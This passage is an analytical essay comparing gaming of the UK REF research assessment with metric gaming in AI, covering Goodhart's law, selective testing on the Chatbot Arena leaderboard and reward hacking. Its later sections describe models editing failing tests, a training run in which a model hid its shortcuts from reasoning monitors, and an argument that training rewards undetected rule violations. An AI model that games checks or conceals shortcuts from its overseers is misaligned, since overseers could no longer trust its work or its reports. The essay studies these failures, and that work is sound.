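A 2017 study by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, which Harris and colleagues also describe, found that evolutionary biologists benefited when their department hired a star, especially if they worked with the star, and that the department then recruited better people. If the star came from another UK department, though, that department may have lost the same benefits. Hiring for research can also harm teaching, which research grades don't measure. McNay told Gibney about a former polytechnic that recruited an entire research group and then had to hire other staff because postgraduates complained about the group's terrible teaching.

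### The Stern review and the 2021 compromise

The government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the REF, partly to reduce such distortions. His 2016 report recommended ending portability, so that only the university where a researcher had produced an output could submit it. Early-career researchers objected that they would have nothing to offer a new employer. The funders compromised by letting both the old and the new employer submit the same output in REF 2021.

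This protected the university that lost a researcher, but the new employer could still submit the work. Hiring therefore raised the new employer's score as much as before, although it no longer took work away from a rival, which matters in a ranking.

The new rules on outputs made some hires more valuable. They required 2.5 outputs per FTE, so a professor employed one day a week added only half an output to the number required but could supply up to five. Under these rules, the invented department had a GPA of 3.24 with all 20 of its researchers, and adding two such professors with five 4* outputs each would raise it to 3.43. In 2014, with everyone submitted, two such hires with four 4* outputs each would have raised it only from 2.85 to 2.95.

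Much therefore depended on the test for fractional contracts. For anyone on 20 to 29 per cent of full-time hours, a university now had to submit a statement with evidence of a "substantive connection" to the unit. If the connection was not good enough, the funders would remove that person's outputs. People with a substantive research post elsewhere, whose research was not clearly connected with the unit, were ineligible. REF 2014 had a weaker version of this rule, without the compulsory statement. (A contract for 30 per cent needed no statement in 2021 either.)

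Harris and colleagues suggest other reasons why star researchers lost value. Panels awarded many more 4* grades in 2021, so each one earned less from a fixed budget. Impact case studies also counted for more, and universities could not bring those in from elsewhere. But universities learned the grades and funding rates after the census date, so these could have discouraged hiring only if universities had anticipated them. Harris and colleagues say at one point that the rule changes had the desired effect, and at another that further research is needed to find out why the gaming stopped. Their evidence better supports the second statement.

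### REF 2029 without a census date

The funders have abolished the census date for the next round, REF 2029. The final guidance, published in November 2026, confirms that the volume measure, the staff total behind each submission, will be an average from HESA's staff records. The University of York's *The HESA return as the basis for the REF volume measure* gives the years to be averaged as 2025/26 and 2026/27. A full-time professor on the payroll for only one of those years therefore counts as half a post. The funders wanted to avoid what REF 2029 called a "census-date cliff-edge", and Times Higher Education linked the change to concern about universities recruiting star researchers just before staff were counted.

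Each output now needs a "substantive link" to the university, but it no longer has to come from the people in that average. REF 2029's guidance of January 2026 defines the link as employment of an author for at least 12 months on at least 0.2 FTE, in a job that included research. The employment must cover either the date of publication or the period when the author did the research, normally within the two years before publication. A job that starts after publication doesn't count, so a university can no longer submit articles that a new professor published before joining.

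The funders had already planned an exception for books and other work that takes a long time, and they set its terms in December 2025, according to REF 2029's change log. A university can submit a long work from an author's previous job if it hired the author within five years of publication and still employs them when it makes its submission. If a historian moves to a new university in 2027, that university can therefore submit a book they published in 2024, but not an article from the same year. For such books, the submission deadline of 24 November 2028 works rather like a census date.

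The final REF 2029 guidance keeps these arrangements, and its contents list still has sections on the substantive link, former staff and the long-form exception. The consultant Angharad Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, reports that much of the new material on outputs covers the practical details of earlier decisions. Universities must also be able to show that each output is eligible.

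A professor with several good papers about to appear would still be worth hiring for one day a week under the new rules. Someone who joins in September 2027 adds nothing to the volume measure, which stops at the end of 2026/27, but the university can submit what they publish from then until the end of 2028. The definition requires the university to have "enabled" the research, but a suitable contract on the day of publication is enough to establish the link.

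### Who loses from the new rules?

Early-career researchers have the most obvious complaint. Before 2014, a young researcher with good publications could use the hiring rush to get a better job, and one told Gibney that it gave people like her "a bit of agency". Now the university that hires a researcher gets no REF credit for an article they published before their first research job. Their doctoral university can't submit the article either if its only link to the work is through a student.

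The funders say that the substantive link encourages universities to hire people for their future work and gives credit to the university that made the research possible. They added the long-form exception so that universities would keep investing in slower kinds of research. The exception helps some newcomers, because the author need not have held a university research post when the book came out. It does not help a scientist with two excellent articles, although an employer may still treat those articles as the best available sign of the scientist's future work.

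The old system could also hurt young researchers. Some considered delaying publication until after the deadline so that they would have more to submit in the next round, and anyone who finished a doctorate just after a census date faced fewer job openings. Steadier hiring should help them.

The objection about redundancies is harder to answer. A university that cuts jobs in a department can still submit what the dismissed researchers published while they worked there. Suppose the invented department had dismissed six of its 20 researchers before the 2025/26 count. It would need 35 outputs instead of 50, could still choose from everything the six had published there, and would see its GPA rise from 3.24 to 3.34. It would lose some funding but save six salaries.

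The funders can reply, on their own principle, that the university did pay for that research. They also bar a university from claiming work that appeared after its author left through compulsory redundancy, and its code of practice must explain how it will treat eligible work by people it has made redundant. The ban covers only compulsory redundancy, so if a researcher takes voluntary severance, the university can still submit an article that comes out within two years of the research they did there.

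## What does the case show about metrics in AI?

AI researchers often quote Strathern's sentence about measures and targets, but they rarely discuss the assessments behind it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), a typical case, cites Strathern alongside Goodhart and Campbell to warn that a leaderboard score can lose its validity once developers build systems to raise it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a slightly closer example in its entry on Goodhart's law. The entry describes a hypothetical university that promotes researchers by their number of papers, which leads them to split one paper into three, but the example does not involve the RAE.

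*Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) discusses the REF as work that generative AI could help with. It compares AI scores with the published 2021 grades in one unit of assessment, and suggests that universities could use such scores to choose their outputs more cheaply and with less bias. But a tool that predicted panel grades well would also help universities pick their highest-scoring outputs, which would make submissions even less representative of their departments' research.

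*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) comes closest to a theory of both research assessment and AI metrics. It models any competition that ranks people by a proxy. Braganza counts expert judgement as a proxy if it ends in a ranking, which would cover the REF, and likens the proxy to the objective function that a machine-learning system maximises. This likeness is an analogy, so the British record can suggest what to look for in AI but isn't evidence about how AI developers or AI systems behave.

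### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to confuse. In each, a "regulator" has a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, and acts on *M*.

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If *M* = *G* + noise, whoever picks the highest *M* picks good luck along with quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
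- Extremal Goodhart occurs when *M* tracks *G* in the ordinary range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the link. A teacher who raises pupils' marks has changed *M* and taught them nothing.
- Adversarial Goodhart needs another party with different goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill.

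Selective submission and hiring before the census date are adversarial, and work much like the cobra bounty. The funders attached a reward to the grade, and universities raised the grade by means other than better research. A unit's GPA depends on how good its research is and on whose research the panel sees. Leaving people out changes only whose research the panel sees, and hiring a professor for one day a week does mostly the same.

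The case only partly fits Manheim and Garrabrant's description, in which the regulator overlooks a cause or assumes it is fixed. The funders had let universities choose whom to submit, so it was mainly readers of league tables who overlooked this choice.

Noise in the panels' grading played little part in selective submission, because universities had to choose work before the panels graded it. They could pick work they expected to do well, but not work a panel had happened to overrate.

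### Choosing the best of many versions

Some AI developers have been able to choose which scores to publish after seeing them. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

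In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the operators let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions tested by Meta and ten by Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories.

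Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score. Each score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that all ten noise terms fall below *x* standard deviations is Φ(*x*)¹⁰, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that one does. The largest of the ten averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the published score will on average be about 1.5σ too high, without the developer having improved anything.

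We need a value for σ to express this in Arena points. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent margins, σ is about 11 points.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess in the best score | In Arena points, if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
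| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |

These are small amounts of luck, but the leaderboard was crowded. Four other models sat between the two identical copies.

In practice a developer's versions differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. A gap that wide probably isn't all noise. If true quality varies between versions as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead is real, and picking the winner gives users a better model. The size of the total gain is unclear from the paper's simulations, which show about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

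The paper also doesn't show how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores. Many of them worked for Cohere, a competitor whose models were on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals' models. They disclose this, and it has no bearing on the argument about noise.

As with selective submission, the public sees the best of a larger set. But the papers that a university submits did earn their grades, and the mistake is to apply the average to people who were not in the submission. An Arena score chosen from ten is too high even for the model it describes. On the other hand, nobody has to use the nine versions that a developer discards, while students may well be taught by the lecturers whom a university left out. (Singh and colleagues add that nothing guaranteed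 that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.)

Developers could also train their models to do well on the Arena. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent lifted its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test of similar prompts, but had limited benefit on other tasks. They estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, which gave them more to train on. Models that learn what visitors ask for may serve those visitors better. But *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences.

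Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. A limit of three alone would leave a bias of 0.85σ. Publishing every score resembles the REF's rule that universities submit all their research staff. Developers could respond by first testing versions on their own panels of users, but this would do less harm than it might seem to, because a version's luck with one set of voters doesn't carry over to the next. For the same reason, the operators could remove the advantage gained from luck by scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after it was chosen.

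### Penalties and reward hacking

A leaderboard score affects which model a developer releases, while a training score affects how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward from a program or another model. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might edit a failing test so that it passes.

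A flawed reward doesn't always do damage. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained systems in small artificial worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner, using rewards that only partly matched the true objective. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, performance on the true objective rose and then fell as they optimised the system more strongly for the flawed reward, while the other cases showed no such fall.

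Developers can try to penalise reward hacking, but this may lead to a different form of it. When the UK funders barred universities from leaving out research staff, the universities left out weak outputs instead. A training run at Google had a similar result.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the working it produces before its answer. If an admitted shortcut earns less reward than a hidden one, such training encourages the model to hide it. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent.

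The 61 per cent figure is easy to misread because it measures how often hacking-related terms appeared. If the 26 per cent rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model seems to have written much less about its hacks while still acknowledging most of them.

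This was one small run and not part of any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the comparison run, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. The pressure also made shortcuts harder to find, because the written reasoning is one place developers can look for them. That is a good reason not to reward or penalise what a model writes there.

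Baum (2026) makes a more general argument about penalties in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Suppose a task is worth 1 point, and breaking a safety rule raises the chance of completing it from 50 to 90 per cent. A monitor catches the violation with probability *p* and deducts 2 points when it does. Breaking the rule then earns 0.9 − 2*p* points on average and obeying it earns 0.5, so training favours the violation whenever *p* is below 0.2. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but more training can also lower *p* by making the system better at evading the monitor. Baum therefore argues that, under current methods, more training can make the system less safe.

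Baum argues from incentives and doesn't say how often real models behave this way. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If these models are cheating less, and not just in ways that are harder to detect, then reward hacking need not get worse as models improve.

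### Where the comparison fails

AI developers are more like universities than AI models are. Developers read the rules, and they can lobby the people who write them. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of the Arena's problems built up through concessions to large companies. Similarly, the Russell Group reportedly threatened to sue the English funding council.

A university that leaves out a third of a department has decided to do so, but a model can game a metric without intending to. It may stop mentioning shortcuts simply because training made such sentences less likely. It is therefore doubtful whether reward hacking belongs under adversarial Goodhart, which assumes a party with its own goals. Where a model has no such goals, causal or extremal Goodhart may describe the failure better.

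Universities also answer to their staff, who can object, complain to a union or talk to a journalist. Many staff care about research for its own sake, and in Braganza's model, the amount of corruption settles at a level that depends partly on how much people want to do their jobs well. An AI model's only restraint comes from its training, and that training may have taught it the shortcut.

Experts judge REF submissions, whereas anyone can vote on the Arena and a program may assign the rewards in training. This difference matters less for selective submission, because even experts can't mark down a researcher whose work was never submitted.

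A model in training can exploit a flaw in its reward within days, while universities are assessed only every six or seven years. But AI developers can also replace a benchmark quickly and repeat a training run with one rule changed, as Google did in its comparison. Nobody could repeat the 2021 REF under the 2014 rules, which is partly why it remains unclear what ended the hiring cycle. The funders can run pilots, but a university has little reason to game an exercise that doesn't affect its funding or ranking.
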